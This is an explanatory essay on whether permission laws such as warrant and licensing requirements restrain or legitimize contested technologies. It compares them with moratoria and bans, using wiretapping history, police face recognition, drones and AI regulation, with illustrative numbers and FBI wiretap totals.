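# Do Permission Laws Restrain a Technology or Legitimize Its Spread?

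## Permission laws, moratoria and bans

Legislators can allow a contested technology on conditions or forbid it. A permission law requires the user to first obtain a judge's warrant, a regulator's licence, the consent of the people affected, or a favourable safety review. A prohibition may last for a fixed time or have no planned end. American and European lawmakers have tried both approaches on technologies as different as wiretapping and genetically modified crops, and they are weighing both for artificial intelligence.

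People disagree about whether permission laws limit a technology more than moratoria or bans do. Supporters of permission laws expect the conditions to restrict a technology's use, while critics expect a legal route to make the technology respectable and help it spread. Testing either view requires clear definitions, because "ban" in particular covers laws that work in quite different ways.

### Kinds of law

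A *conditional permission law* allows a technology, or one use of it, to anyone who meets stated conditions. A clear example is the federal wiretap law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1968. Its conditions are set out in the U.S. Code, under *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*. An investigator who wants to listen to a suspect's calls must apply to a judge in writing and under oath. The judge may approve the wiretap only after finding probable cause to believe that someone is involved in a listed offence and that the wiretap will pick up communications about it. The judge must also find that ordinary investigation has failed, or would probably fail or be too dangerous. An order lasts at most thirty days, and an extension requires a new application. In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, specially designated officers may start listening first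 but must apply within forty-eight hours.

Such a law differs from an ordinary safety rule in its default. A noise limit lets a factory run its machines without asking anybody, and an inspector has to catch the breach afterwards and prove it. Under a licence the burden moves to the applicant, who must show before acting that the conditions hold. If the authority is slow or cannot make up its mind, the answer for the time being is no. The legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit along these lines: an agency's discretionary permission, open to review by the courts, to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. (A wiretap order falls outside their definition, since a judge and not an agency grants it, but it shifts the default in the same way.)

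How far a permission law shifts the default depends on its design. Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum from complete exemption to complete prohibition. Under what they call a specific permit, the agency reviews each applicant's case, and the activity is prohibited until the agency approves it. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who qualifies may go ahead unless the agency later prohibits it, sometimes without having to notify the agency. The lightest general permits are in practice exemptions, so knowing that a licensing law exists is little help in judging how strict it is.

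A *moratorium* is a prohibition intended to be temporary, with an end date or a condition for lifting it. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve historical moratoria, on subjects from whaling to human cloning, and concluded that anyone drafting one has to decide which activities it covers, who adopts it and whom it binds, and what will end it. The Virginia General Assembly's *Act to place a moratorium on the use of unmanned aircraft systems* (2013) settled all of these in one page. It barred state and local police and regulatory agencies from using drones before July 1, 2015, with exceptions for uses such as child abduction alerts, urgent search and rescue, and related training. It also required a state department to draft model rules for police drones, in preparation for their use after the moratorium.

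A moratorium is designed to leave open what follows it. Herzog and Parson list a permanent prohibition, a simple resumption, and a resumption under controls as possible sequels. Virginia chose controls, replacing its moratorium with a search warrant requirement, according to LegiScan's *VA SB1301* (2015). Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer, gave Canadian parliamentarians a similar rationale for pausing police face recognition. In testimony on openparliament.ca, she said a moratorium gives time to find out whether the tool is appropriate at all and, if it is, to put safeguards in place.

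In a *de facto moratorium*, the authority that grants approvals stops granting them, although no law declares a halt. The European Communities, as the European Union was then known in trade law, had a procedure for approving genetically modified products but approved none between October 1998 and May 2003, according to ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. According to the US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the Europeans categorically denied that any moratorium existed. The panel found in 2006 that one had run from June 1999 to August 2003. It called the moratorium general because it applied to every pending application, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. A classification based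 only on the text of statutes would have listed Europe under permission laws throughout those years.

A *ban* is a prohibition with no planned end. In 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors banned city departments from obtaining, retaining, accessing or using face recognition technology, or information obtained from it. The same chapter of the San Francisco Administrative Code sets up a licence system for other surveillance tools, under which departments submit a policy to the Board for approval. For some tools the system is close to a general permit, because a department may start using the tool, submit its policy within a year, and continue unless the Board disapproves.

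A moratorium can also amount to a ban in practice if nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it, as Josh Horton points out in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (2025), a guide to proposals for restricting solar geoengineering. Horton's example is the moratorium on germ line gene therapy, which alters human DNA in ways that children inherit.

A *use prohibition* forbids certain applications of a technology but not the technology itself. A 2024 Colorado bill, for example, would have stopped landlords from setting rents by algorithm. Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, preferred this approach for face recognition, telling parliamentarians that a ban or moratorium made more sense for specific uses than for the technology itself, according to openparliament.ca (2019). *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sorts seventy-five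 American bills on AI and discrimination by method, including the Colorado bill. Outright prohibitions were rare, which the chapter suggests may be because they stifle experimentation. Many more bills left the use legal but required notice, testing or human involvement. A Louisiana bill on the list would have barred healthcare providers from deciding on a patient's care based solely on an AI system's determination. It can be read as banning decisions by AI alone or as permitting the use of AI if a person takes part, and the practical result is the same.

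A *capability prohibition* forbids building or releasing a system that can do a stated thing, whatever its intended use. Congress enacted one in 1992 for radio scanners. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Communications Commission must refuse authorization to any scanning receiver that is "capable of" picking up cellular phone frequencies or that a user could readily alter to do so. Unlike the wiretap law, which depends on why somebody is listening, the scanner rule depends only on what the radio can do. Lawmakers have to update such a rule as the technology changes. By 1999 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives was recommending a bill to extend the restrictions to frequencies for newer digital phones and to stop people modifying scanners already on sale. The 1992 rule also works through an existing licensing system, by making one class of device ineligible.

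### Constraint and legitimation

The debate over permission laws concerns two effects, which one law can produce at once. *Constraint* is a reduction in a technology's uses, users or purposes compared with what would have happened without the law. *Legitimation* is an increase in the technology's use or acceptance because the law marks it as permitted.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that without any law ten police departments would each run 100 face recognition searches a year, or 1,000 in all. A new law requires a warrant for each search, and the average falls to 30. If the same ten departments remain the only users, the total drops to 300. But suppose forty other departments had stayed away because they feared lawsuits or bad press, and the law settles their doubts. Fifty departments at 30 searches each run 1,500, so total use rises by half even though use per department falls by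 70 percent. The total passes its old level once thirty-four departments take part. Whether the law restrains the technology therefore depends on how many new departments it attracts, which is usually unknown.

Use of a technology can grow after a permission law for reasons other than legitimation. Prices fall, software improves, and people grow used to a practice through repeated exposure, with or without a law (*normalization*). A law may also restrain a technology less than a drop in use suggests if the drop comes from *displacement*, a shift from a regulated technique to a less regulated one that serves the same purpose. For example, police who find warrants for phone calls burdensome may turn to other records that give them much the same information.

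Two observations by Biber and Ruhl show how permits can both restrain a technology and legitimize it. Permits act as barriers to entry, and because much of the cost of applying is fixed, they weigh most on small applicants, while existing holders find renewal easy. A licence may therefore limit the number of users while making existing holders more secure. Biber and Ruhl also note that even an undemanding general permit signals that an agency is supervising the activity, whereas an exemption signals the opposite. If the public finds that supervision reassuring, acceptance may rise even where the conditions restrict very little.

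### Measuring spread

"Spread" can mean more uses, more users, a wider range of purposes, or greater public acceptance. One of these often changes without the others, and each causes its own problems.

The number of wiretaps doesn't measure how much each one intercepts. The *Wiretap Report 2025*, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts compiles from judges' and prosecutors' figures, includes a federal wiretap in a California murder investigation that intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days. It counts as one wiretap. The number of jurisdictions that allow wiretaps is also a poor guide to how many use them. Forty-eight American jurisdictions, including the federal government, had laws allowing court-ordered wiretaps in 2025, but only twenty-five reported using them. The range of purposes matters too, because police can adopt a tool for murder cases and later use it for minor ones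 while the number of users stays flat.

Acceptance also depends heavily on purpose. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Facial Recognition* summarizes work by Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern, who reports that people are fairly comfortable with the government using face recognition to investigate major crimes but much less comfortable with its use to track people at political rallies or Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. A single figure for "support for face recognition" would average over these differences, which legislators need to know about.

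### The missing comparison

Whether a permission law restrained a technology or legitimized its spread depends on what would have happened without the law. Researchers can't observe that, so they compare a place with its own past or with other places. Both comparisons are unreliable when the technology is contested.

One reason is that places choose their own laws. San Francisco's police had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, two years before the city voted for its ban, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported at the time of the vote. Someone who compares San Francisco with a city that kept the technology legal may therefore credit the ban for restraint that the police were already showing. The error can also run the other way, since a legislature may pass a warrant law because its police are already keen to use the tool.

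Use of a banned technology is hard to detect because people who break the ban do not report it. Even before San Francisco's ban took effect, city supervisor Aaron Peskin said it was unclear how many departments were using surveillance tools and for what.

Permission laws, by contrast, produce statistics as they operate. The U.S. Code requires reports on wiretap orders, including the offence, the agency and the length of the interception. Biber and Ruhl list this as an advantage of specific permits, since regulators can add up the applications to see how widespread an activity is. General permits give regulators less information. Comparing official counts under a ban with those under a permission law can mislead. If police ran 500 secret wiretaps a year under a ban and 300 wiretaps, all authorized, under the warrant law that replaced it, the official count would rise from zero to 300 even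 though wiretapping had fallen by 40 percent.

No direct comparison is available, so the evidence comes from several sources, each with gaps. Official counts show how many uses were legally authorized, but not how many bypassed the legal process or why the total changed. Reported wiretap authorizations fell 24 percent in 2025 with no new wiretap law to explain it. Part of the drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose total fell from 1,157 to 416 because, the agency said, it had cleared a backlog the year before. Prosecutors had sent no matching data for 329 of the wiretaps that judges reported, and the count excludes some interceptions, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), the judiciary's announcement of the figures.

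Before-and-after comparisons can show whether use changed in one place when its law changed, but not whether the law or something else that year, such as a cheaper device, caused the change. Case and court records give the closest view of what particular users did and the consequences they faced for violations, but they don't show how common such conduct is. Cross-country comparisons can reveal large differences that persist for decades, but countries differ in far more than one law. Surveys can measure what people say they accept, and survey experiments can test whether mentioning a safeguard changes their answers, but neither shows what people or police departments will do.

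### Who has to obey

Most of the evidence comes from four technologies. Wiretapping is the interception of calls and messages in transit, and its warrant laws bind the state, because police do the wiretapping. Laws on drones, aircraft with no pilot on board, bind the state when police fly them and private firms when companies use them for work such as filming or surveying. Biometric systems identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits. Rules on police face recognition bind the state, while consent laws bind companies that collect biometric data. Genetically modified crops, plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, come mostly from private seed companies, which need a government's approval before they can sell them.

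A legislature can order its own police to stop using a technology and make them publish figures, while firms answer to regulators and courts and weigh what a violation will cost them. Laws aimed at one group often leave the other free. When the ACLU of Virginia urged the governor to sign the 2013 drone moratorium, it stressed that the moratorium placed no limit on private development or testing. The two groups also sometimes overlap. Kugler notes that private companies working for government agencies have collected people's photographs from public websites, so a rule that binds only the police, or only the companies, can miss part of the same search.

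## Why safeguards might restrain a technology or legitimize it

American lawyers argued over whether safeguards restrain or legitimize wiretapping long before face recognition or AI. Much of the argument goes back to Katz v. United States (1967). FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth that Katz used to pass on betting information. The Supreme Court held that listening in was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and that the agents should have gotten a judge's approval first. Katz won, but the Court also noted the agents' restraint (they listened on six occasions and avoided other callers) and indicated that a judge could have authorized exactly what they did.

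Ralph Spritzer, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought this remark might matter more than the verdict. In *Electronic Surveillance by Leave of the Magistrate* (1969), he warned that Katz "may result in a major increase in the quantum of eavesdropping" by government agents. Earlier in 1967, the Court had struck down a New York statute that let judges authorize up to sixty days of eavesdropping without requiring the police to name a particular crime. The tone of that opinion discouraged anyone hoping to draft a better statute. After Katz, legislators knew that a carefully written statute could survive. Congress passed a wiretapping law in 1968, after members had introduced bills without success since the Second World War. Reported court orders rose in the following years, though nobody had a reliable count of earlier secret taps.

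Herman Schwartz, another law professor, expressed the worry in the title of an article that year, *The Legitimation of Electronic Eavesdropping* (1969). According to Spritzer, Schwartz doubted that the police needed eavesdropping at all and thought Congress should have left the rules to the Court. Schwartz had already made much of this argument in *The Wiretapping Problem Today*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union that appeared in the Congressional Record (1965) while federal law still prohibited wiretapping.

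### The legitimation argument step by step

Later writers on privacy and AI have added to what Schwartz and Spritzer began. Put together, their argument runs as follows.

1. More than price holds a contested technology back. Some possible users stay away because they fear lawsuits, inadmissible evidence or bad publicity.
2. A permission law removes that fear for anyone who follows the procedure.
3. The procedure costs users little in return, because the people who grant approval seldom refuse it and the regulated organizations largely decide what compliance involves.
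4. Use grows, and people who see more of it come to mind it less.
5. Courts and legislators judge what is reasonable partly by what people already put up with, so the limits loosen.

The argument can lead to either of two conclusions, which need different amounts of proof. One is that a permission law leads to more use than a ban would, which requires only that the law allow more use than would have occurred despite the ban. The other is that a permission law leads to more use than no law at all, which requires that fear of lawsuits and publicity had been deterring a great many users. Spritzer's warning about Katz is closer to the second, since before 1967 investigators needed no warrant to use microphones that did not physically intrude on a suspect's premises.

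### Legal certainty brings in new users

Organizations with reputations to protect gain the most from a clear legal route. In 2020 Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition software to police departments until the country had a strong law based on human rights, as the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog recount in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Amazon stopped such sales for a year and IBM left the business. If Microsoft meant what it said, a permission law would have added a large supplier to the market. Clearview AI, which had built a database of three billion faces from the internet, kept selling without waiting for a law. The lack of a law was therefore holding back some firms while others took the business.

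Schwartz expected the same among American states. In 1962, witnesses told the Senate Judiciary Committee that if Congress legalized wiretapping, officials in states such as Pennsylvania, Florida and Connecticut would immediately seek the power. A district attorney from Iowa testified that organized crime was no real problem there but that wiretapping would be a valuable tool anyway. Schwartz also had a precedent for the spread from one device to the next. Statutes in New York, Nevada, Massachusetts and Oregon originally covered only wiretaps, but by 1965 they covered eavesdropping on all conversations, including with hidden microphones.

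He also predicted that any list of eligible crimes would grow. In March 1961, Attorney General Robert Kennedy said he favoured wiretapping only for certain capital offences, naming murder, treason and kidnapping. His department's 1962 bill added extortion, bribery, narcotics and gambling offences, and at the hearings he conceded that robbery perhaps belonged there too. The act Congress passed in 1968 covers robbery, embezzlement, theft and bankruptcy fraud. The prediction held up well, but the list grew during years of bargaining over bills, while wiretapping was still illegal. Its growth therefore shows that legislators found it hard to maintain limits, not that permission itself had loosened them.

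### Approval becomes a formality

A safeguard that relies on officials refusing requests is weak if they never refuse. Schwartz quoted an earlier study's finding that it was "practically unheard of" for a judge to refuse a district attorney a wiretap order. District attorneys in New York and Queens said they sometimes had to change their papers but had never been denied. Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York judge, did recall turning down some police applications, mostly for taps on individual prostitutes, but none that concerned gambling.

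The procedure is part of the reason, along with the judges themselves. A judge hears only one side, in secret and usually with little time. Prosecutors can often choose which judge to ask. Most taps produce nothing that reaches a courtroom, so the people overheard never learn of them and cannot complain. Spritzer made similar points and added that judges would be even less inclined to refuse when the attorney general said national security was at stake.

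Schwartz thought that making orders easy to get could even encourage illegal tapping. Under a ban, a prosecutor might be unable to use evidence from a secret tap. Once orders were available, an officer could tap a line without one, see whether it produced anything useful, and then apply for an order. The total number of taps would then include both the authorized taps and the illegal trial taps that produced nothing useful.

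### Regulated firms decide what compliance means

When the regulated party is a company, there may be no judge in the process. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, by the privacy law scholar Ari Waldman, recounts how the employers' lawyers and compliance staff turned a duty to achieve equal treatment into procedures, such as written policies, diversity officers and appeals processes. Companies sued for discrimination then pointed to the procedures as proof of fair treatment. Federal courts accepted them as evidence and eventually deferred to them on what the law required.

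Waldman believes privacy law has gone the same way. Companies fill in impact assessments, hire chief privacy officers and put consent buttons on their websites, and with enough repetition lawmakers come to see these practices as what privacy law is. He counted eleven proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in Congress over about four years, and thirty-nine bills and two ballot initiatives in twenty-eight states. Most combined individual rights with internal compliance in much the same way, even though the legislatures agreed on little else.

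Edelman's example is hard to use against permission laws in particular, because Title VII is a prohibition. Employers could weaken it in practice because "discriminate" is a standard that needs interpretation, and they interpreted it first. A ban on police use of face recognition leaves less to interpret, but so does a licence with a numerical limit. The mechanism depends on how much interpretation the text leaves to the people it binds, and that varies among permission laws and among bans.

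In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute criticizes the assumption that transparency and due process can by themselves restrain power, which she calls procedural fetishism. She argues that it legitimizes the power it was supposed to check, and she cites psychological research in which people's sense of justice depended more on how an authority reached a decision than on the decision itself. If that is right, a procedure that looks fair makes people more willing to accept a decision even when it doesn't change the outcome. Zalnieriute says that courts reviewing state surveillance have also focused on procedure, examining how strict the safeguards are and avoiding the question of whether the surveillance is necessary or works.

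Some of her examples are better evidence about public relations than about law. Facebook created its Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions and not the company's overall policies, and no authority can use the board to refuse Facebook anything. She also cites a review of twenty-six studies of European and American data privacy laws. None of the studies found a meaningful effect on people's privacy. That would count against the view that these laws restrain companies, but it doesn't show that the laws increased data collection, as they would have to do to legitimize it.

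Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about AI policy in *Against AI Half Measures*. They call rules "half measures" when they are too weak for the risks they address. Such rules are often procedural, narrow or hard to enforce, and typical examples are audits, assessments and certifications. A company that has made its system less biased, for example, still has a system that others can use to manipulate or dominate people. Selinger and Hartzog similarly argued in 2020 that perfectly accurate face recognition might be more dangerous, because officials would find it irresistible and use it more. On that view, a successful safety review can promote a technology, because a tool that passes is a better tool.

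But Hartzog and colleagues are less opposed to conditions than the title of their 2025 essay suggests. They call these measures necessary starting points and object to relying on them alone. They want outright prohibitions for the most dangerous designs and, for much of the rest, legal duties of loyalty and care, rules about design, controls that apply before release, and a private right of action, which lets affected people sue violators themselves. Several of those are conditions on a lawful activity. The dispute is partly about which conditions to impose, and a permission law with a real power of refusal and a right to sue could satisfy much of their criticism.

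### People grow used to it, and courts follow

Finally, Hartzog (2024) expects in *Two AI Truths and a Lie* that protest at each new form of data collection will fade over time into habit or "a begrudging and fatalistic acceptance". In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that this process starts with uses that look harmless or even helpful, and concludes that only a prohibition can stop it.

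Scholars in this camp call large intrusions chops and small ones nicks. Using a face search app to stalk a stranger is a chop, while a shop recognizing its customers' faces is a nick. Courts and regulators look for serious harm to a particular person, so they act on chops but not nicks. They also tend to treat anyone who clicked "agree" or walked into the shop as having accepted the terms. No single nick seems worth fighting, but after enough of them, people come to see intrusions they would once have called chops as ordinary.

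Under American constitutional law, normalization can weaken privacy protection without any legislator voting for it. Since Katz, the Fourth Amendment has protected privacy that people can reasonably expect. If everyone expects to be on camera, filming them violates no such expectation, and the police need no warrant to do it. Waldman describes normalization as "the confusion of frequency with propriety", and he cites the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who argue that when a politician keeps doing outlandish things, people come to see that behavior as more normal and therefore less bad.

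People became used to security cameras and phones that unlock by face mainly because the devices were everywhere. A permission law that keeps a practice rare should slow habituation. The normalization argument counts against permission laws only if they increase the number of uses or if official approval makes each use easier to accept. Survey experiments can test the effect of approval.

### The case for constraint

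Defenders of permission laws start with the individual user's decision whether to apply. Under the 1968 act, an investigator who wants a wiretap needs a senior official's authorization before applying to a judge. At the federal level that official is the attorney general or an assistant attorney general, and in a state it is the principal prosecutor. Each step takes time and puts somebody's name on the request. Many investigators will decide that their case doesn't justify the effort, and on this account most of the restraint comes from applications they never file.

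A law can restrain use even when judges approve nearly every request, if officials screen out weak requests first. Frank Hogan, the district attorney of New York County, told a Senate subcommittee that his office had used wiretaps in only 20 to 22 investigations a year over ten years, out of some 34,000 matters a year. Schwartz found that hard to reconcile with Hogan's statement that without wiretapping New York's fight against organized crime would be "virtually crippled". But a defender of court orders would hope to see such limited use, provided unauthorized taps were not making up the difference.

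According to Selinger and Hartzog, American police in 2020 could run a stranger's photograph through a face recognition database without suspicion, a judge's approval or the person's knowledge, and at least a quarter of state and local departments had access to such a system. Selinger and Hartzog ask why the country has no federal rules comparable to those for wiretaps. Hartzog argues for a ban using the concept of obscurity, the protection people have because finding things out about them takes effort. The same concept also supports the view that safeguards can restrain a technology, because a warrant requirement restores some of that effort.

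Legal procedure also creates records that people can use to challenge surveillance. Under the 1968 act, the target of a wiretap normally receives notice within ninety days of its end, and prosecutors who want to use a recording at trial must first give the defence the order and the application. Defendants can then ask the court to exclude the evidence. But other people whose calls the police overheard learn of it only if the judge thinks they should. A finding that surveillance was lawful can also remove remedies. When the government argued that some of its eavesdropping on the defendants in the Chicago riot case had been lawful on security grounds, Spritzer pointed out that if it won, those defendants could not sue over the intrusion or find out whether it had helped the prosecution.

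How long a law lasts also matters. A ban gives the people it binds a reason to campaign against it, and officials are good at campaigning. In 1961 Hogan dismissed an indictment against seven narcotics dealers because a federal court had said that introducing wiretap evidence was a federal crime, though prosecutors had known that for years. Schwartz, citing the New York Times, says Hogan timed the dismissal to pressure Congress, which was considering a wiretapping bill. A warrant law gives the same officials a reason to keep it, because the evidence they gather under it is admissible.

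Orin Kerr, a law professor who writes on searches and surveillance, offers a more general reason to expect that law can keep up with technology, which he calls equilibrium adjustment. When a new tool greatly increases or reduces the power of the police, courts raise or lower Fourth Amendment protection to restore the earlier balance. Wiretapping law fits the theory, though the courts adjusted slowly. In Olmstead v. United States (1928), the Supreme Court let federal agents use about five months of a bootlegger's telephone calls as evidence without a warrant, because nobody had physically entered his premises. Katz reversed that approach thirty-nine years later. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court extended protection again, this time to records of where a person's phone had been.

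Critics reply that a court needs a fixed baseline for measuring the balance. If judges use present expectations after the public has grown used to the tool, the court will restore less privacy than people started with. Kerr's theory and the normalization argument therefore predict opposite long-run outcomes, though both are consistent with occasional strict rulings.

### Bans that officials can ignore

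Wiretapping before 1968 is the best example for the view that permission laws restrain a technology, because the United States already had a ban. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 banned intercepting a call and divulging its contents. In 1941 the Justice Department decided that tapping was legal if nobody divulged the results, and that an agent who passed them to a superior was not divulging them. Schwartz wrote in a later encyclopedia entry that this reading left the statute with little effect.

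The result was a great deal of surveillance without records. Attorney General Herbert Brownell said in 1954 that the FBI had as many as 200 taps at one time. In the early 1960s, a tax agent in Miami tapped telephones extensively and called colleagues around the country to pass on whatever concerned their areas, without recording what he told whom. Courts later held long proceedings to determine which prosecutions he had tainted. Even Justice Department lawyers sometimes mistook information from hidden microphones for information from live informants, because the FBI's reports did not clearly distinguish the two.

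Many people concluded that the country should legalize wiretapping and supervise it. Schwartz disagreed, arguing that police who ignored a prohibition would also ignore the limits of a warrant law whenever they found them inconvenient, and that states with court orders already proved it. He quoted a two-year study which found that officers there tapped more often without an order than with one. In New York City, police orders rose from 124 in 1958 to 671 in 1964, but because officers also tapped without orders, the rise might mean more tapping or that officers had begun to ask for permission.

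Schwartz wanted a strongly enforced ban. He proposed that no state or federal court admit wiretap evidence, that grand juries regularly investigate violations, that victims be able to sue for minimum punitive damages and legal fees, and that telephone companies lock their junction boxes and report every tap. Nobody can say how well that would have worked, but the proposal does show that section 605 was just one weakly enforced ban. The Justice Department was responsible for prosecuting violations and was itself a leading violator. Any ban on police surveillance faces some version of that problem, but a ban on a company's product need not, because the company does not control the prosecutors.

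Some opponents of more recent proposals for bans repeat the point about enforcement. Selinger and Hartzog quote a June 2020 commentary, published by the research organization RAND, that says the genie of facial recognition "is not going back in the bottle". Its title calls such bans naive. Other opponents prefer guardrails, which they say would reduce AI's harms while keeping benefits that a ban would give up. Hartzog and colleagues call the first argument an inevitability narrative and respond that people design these systems and can prohibit them. They are right that no technology is inevitable, but whether a particular ban would hold depends on who wants to break it and how easily anyone would notice.

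### What each side should expect to find

Both arguments are plausible, and they predict the same thing for some kinds of evidence. The table lists the observations that would favour one over the other.

| Evidence | If a permission law mainly constrains | If a permission law mainly legitimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Use falls when the law replaces unregulated use, then grows no faster than in places without the law | Authorized use climbs year after year, and new agencies or states join soon after the law passes |
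| Approval rates | Close to 100 percent, but applications are few, and fall further when the conditions tighten | Close to 100 percent, and tighter conditions make little difference to the number of applications |
| Purposes | Use stays with the serious purposes that justified the law | The list of purposes lengthens and everyday use moves towards minor cases |
| Attitudes | People accept the use with the safeguard and object without it | Acceptance rises even where the safeguard restricts little, and extends to uses the law does not cover |
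| Use outside the law | Shrinks as users move to the legal route | Continues beside the legal route |

An approval rate alone can't show whether a permission law restrains a technology or legitimizes it, although both sides cite it. If supporters of bans are right, a ban should stay in force with little hidden use. Their opponents should expect exceptions, early repeal, or scandals that reveal how much use continued.

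### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show which quantities matter. Suppose that without any law a technology has 1,000 uses a year. A ban prevents 85 percent of them, which leaves 150. Under a permission law, users apply in 30 percent of the 1,000 cases and the authority approves 99 percent of applications, which gives 297 uses. In another 2 percent of cases users go ahead without applying, which adds 20. The total is 317, about twice as many as under the ban and less than a third of the number without a law.

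Use has fallen by 68 percent even though 99 percent of applications are approved, because in most cases nobody applies. Cutting the approval rate to 80 percent would only reduce total use from 317 to 260. If users applied in 60 percent of cases, total use would rise to 614.

If the ban lapses after two years and nothing replaces it, there are 2 × 150 + 8 × 1,000 = 8,300 uses over ten years, compared with 3,170 under a permission law that lasts throughout. A ban that held for all ten years would have allowed only 1,500. The ban has to stay in force for just over eight of the ten years to result in fewer uses than the permission law, so in this example its expected lifetime matters far more than whether it leaks 10 percent or 20.

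To model legitimation, suppose permission makes use rise by a fixed proportion *g* each year, starting from 317. The ten-year total is then 317 × ((1 + *g*)¹⁰ − 1) / *g*, which reaches 8,300 when *g* is just over 20 percent. At 20 percent growth, from the eighth year onwards, annual use under the permission law is higher than it would have been without a law, and it reaches about 1,640 in the tenth year. In the first five years alone, the law would appear to be working.

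Growth of that size counts as legitimation only if the law caused it. If falling prices would have made both unregulated use and illegal use under the ban grow by 10 percent a year anyway, there would be about 14,150 uses in ten years under the lapsed ban. Use under the permission law would then have to grow by about 31 percent a year to reach the same total.

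## Wiretaps counted under a ban and under a warrant law

Official counts of American wiretaps exist for years under a ban and years under a warrant law. The FBI's records cover 1940 to 1974, and since 1968 judges and prosecutors have had to report court-ordered wiretaps every year. The two counts measure different things, but comparing them gives a rough test of whether the warrant law held wiretapping back or helped it spread.

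### A ban that agents could work around

The first federal ban was an internal rule, issued in 1924 by Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone, that forbade Justice Department staff to tap telephones. The manual of the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, came to list wiretapping under "unethical tactics". The rule did not bind the Treasury's Bureau of Prohibition, which tapped bootleggers' lines throughout the 1920s. In 1930 the government moved that bureau into the Justice Department, which then had one bureau that tapped and another that did not. Attorney General William Mitchell let both tap for limited purposes, with a senior official's approval. This history comes from the *Final Report* (1976) of the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate.

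Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which banned intercepting and divulging calls, looked much stricter. The Justice Department argued that it did not apply to federal agents, but the Supreme Court disagreed in Nardone v. United States (1937). In a second Nardone ruling in 1939, the Court also excluded evidence that agents had found by following up on what they overheard. In March 1940 a new attorney general, Robert Jackson, stopped all FBI wiretapping.

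Jackson's order lasted sixty-seven days. On May 21, 1940, President Roosevelt wrote to him that the Court could not have meant its ruling to cover grave matters of national defence. Roosevelt let Jackson approve listening devices against people suspected of subversive activities, including suspected spies. He asked Jackson to keep the number of devices to a minimum and, as far as possible, to use them only on foreigners. The department's narrow reading of "divulge" in section 605 allowed this. Jackson told a congressman in 1941 that "any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires" and act on what he heard, provided he did not divulge it. Congress knew of this reading and did nothing to change it.

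The exception then grew with little debate. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew Roosevelt's memorandum. Clark quoted it without the sentence about keeping wiretaps to a minimum, and extended it to cases that vitally affected domestic security or put human life in jeopardy. Truman signed it. His aides noticed the omission four years later and drafted an order restoring the 1940 limits, but Truman never issued it. Jackson's prohibition stayed on the books until 1962, when Robert Kennedy rescinded it to make the rules match what the FBI had been doing since May 1940.

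Congress could have replaced the ban with a warrant law in 1954. Attorney General Herbert Brownell wanted to use wiretap evidence in spy trials, and he asked for a statute without a warrant requirement because he thought court staff might leak information. The House amended the bill to require a warrant. The Justice Department did not support the amended bill, and the Senate never formally considered it. The department seems to have preferred the ban, under which it could tap phones but not use the evidence in court, over a law that admitted the evidence but required a judge's approval.

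### The FBI's totals

In November 1975 Attorney General Edward H. Levi gave the Church Committee yearly totals of the FBI's warrantless wiretaps and hidden microphones, which he took from Justice Department records (Levi 1975, *Testimony of the Honorable Edward H. Levi*). The committee published the totals in its report.

| Year | Wiretaps | Microphones | Year | Wiretaps | Microphones | Year | Wiretaps | Microphones |
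|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6 | 6 | 1952 | 285 | 63 | 1964 | 260 | 106 |
| 1941 | 67 | 25 | 1953 | 300 | 52 | 1965 | 233 | 67 |
| 1942 | 304 | 88 | 1954 | 322 | 99 | 1966 | 174 | 10 |
| 1943 | 475 | 193 | 1955 | 214 | 102 | 1967 | 113 | 0 |
| 1944 | 517 | 198 | 1956 | 164 | 71 | 1968 | 82 | 9 |
| 1945 | 519 | 186 | 1957 | 173 | 73 | 1969 | 123 | 14 |
| 1946 | 364 | 84 | 1958 | 166 | 70 | 1970 | 102 | 19 |
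| 1947 | 374 | 81 | 1959 | 120 | 75 | 1971 | 101 | 16 |
| 1948 | 416 | 67 | 1960 | 115 | 74 | 1972 | 108 | 32 |
| 1949 | 471 | 75 | 1961 | 140 | 85 | 1973 | 123 | 40 |
| 1950 | 270 | 61 | 1962 | 198 | 100 | 1974 | 190 | 42 |
| 1951 | 285 | 75 | 1963 | 244 | 83 | | | |

A wiretap that ran from one year into the next counts in both years, and one that agents removed and later reinstated counts twice. Until 1965 nobody had to renew an authorization, so some wiretaps ran for years without review. The totals cover only the FBI. The CIA, for example, recorded 57 people it had targeted with wiretaps or microphones inside the United States between 1947 and 1968.

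The number of wiretaps fell by 78 percent between 1945 and 1960, though section 605 did not change. The committee found that the FBI had relied on wiretaps most heavily during the war and just after it. From at least the early 1960s, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, also limited the number of warrantless devices running at once to about eighty. Officials can evidently restrain themselves under a ban they do not obey, but they can also abandon that restraint whenever they like.

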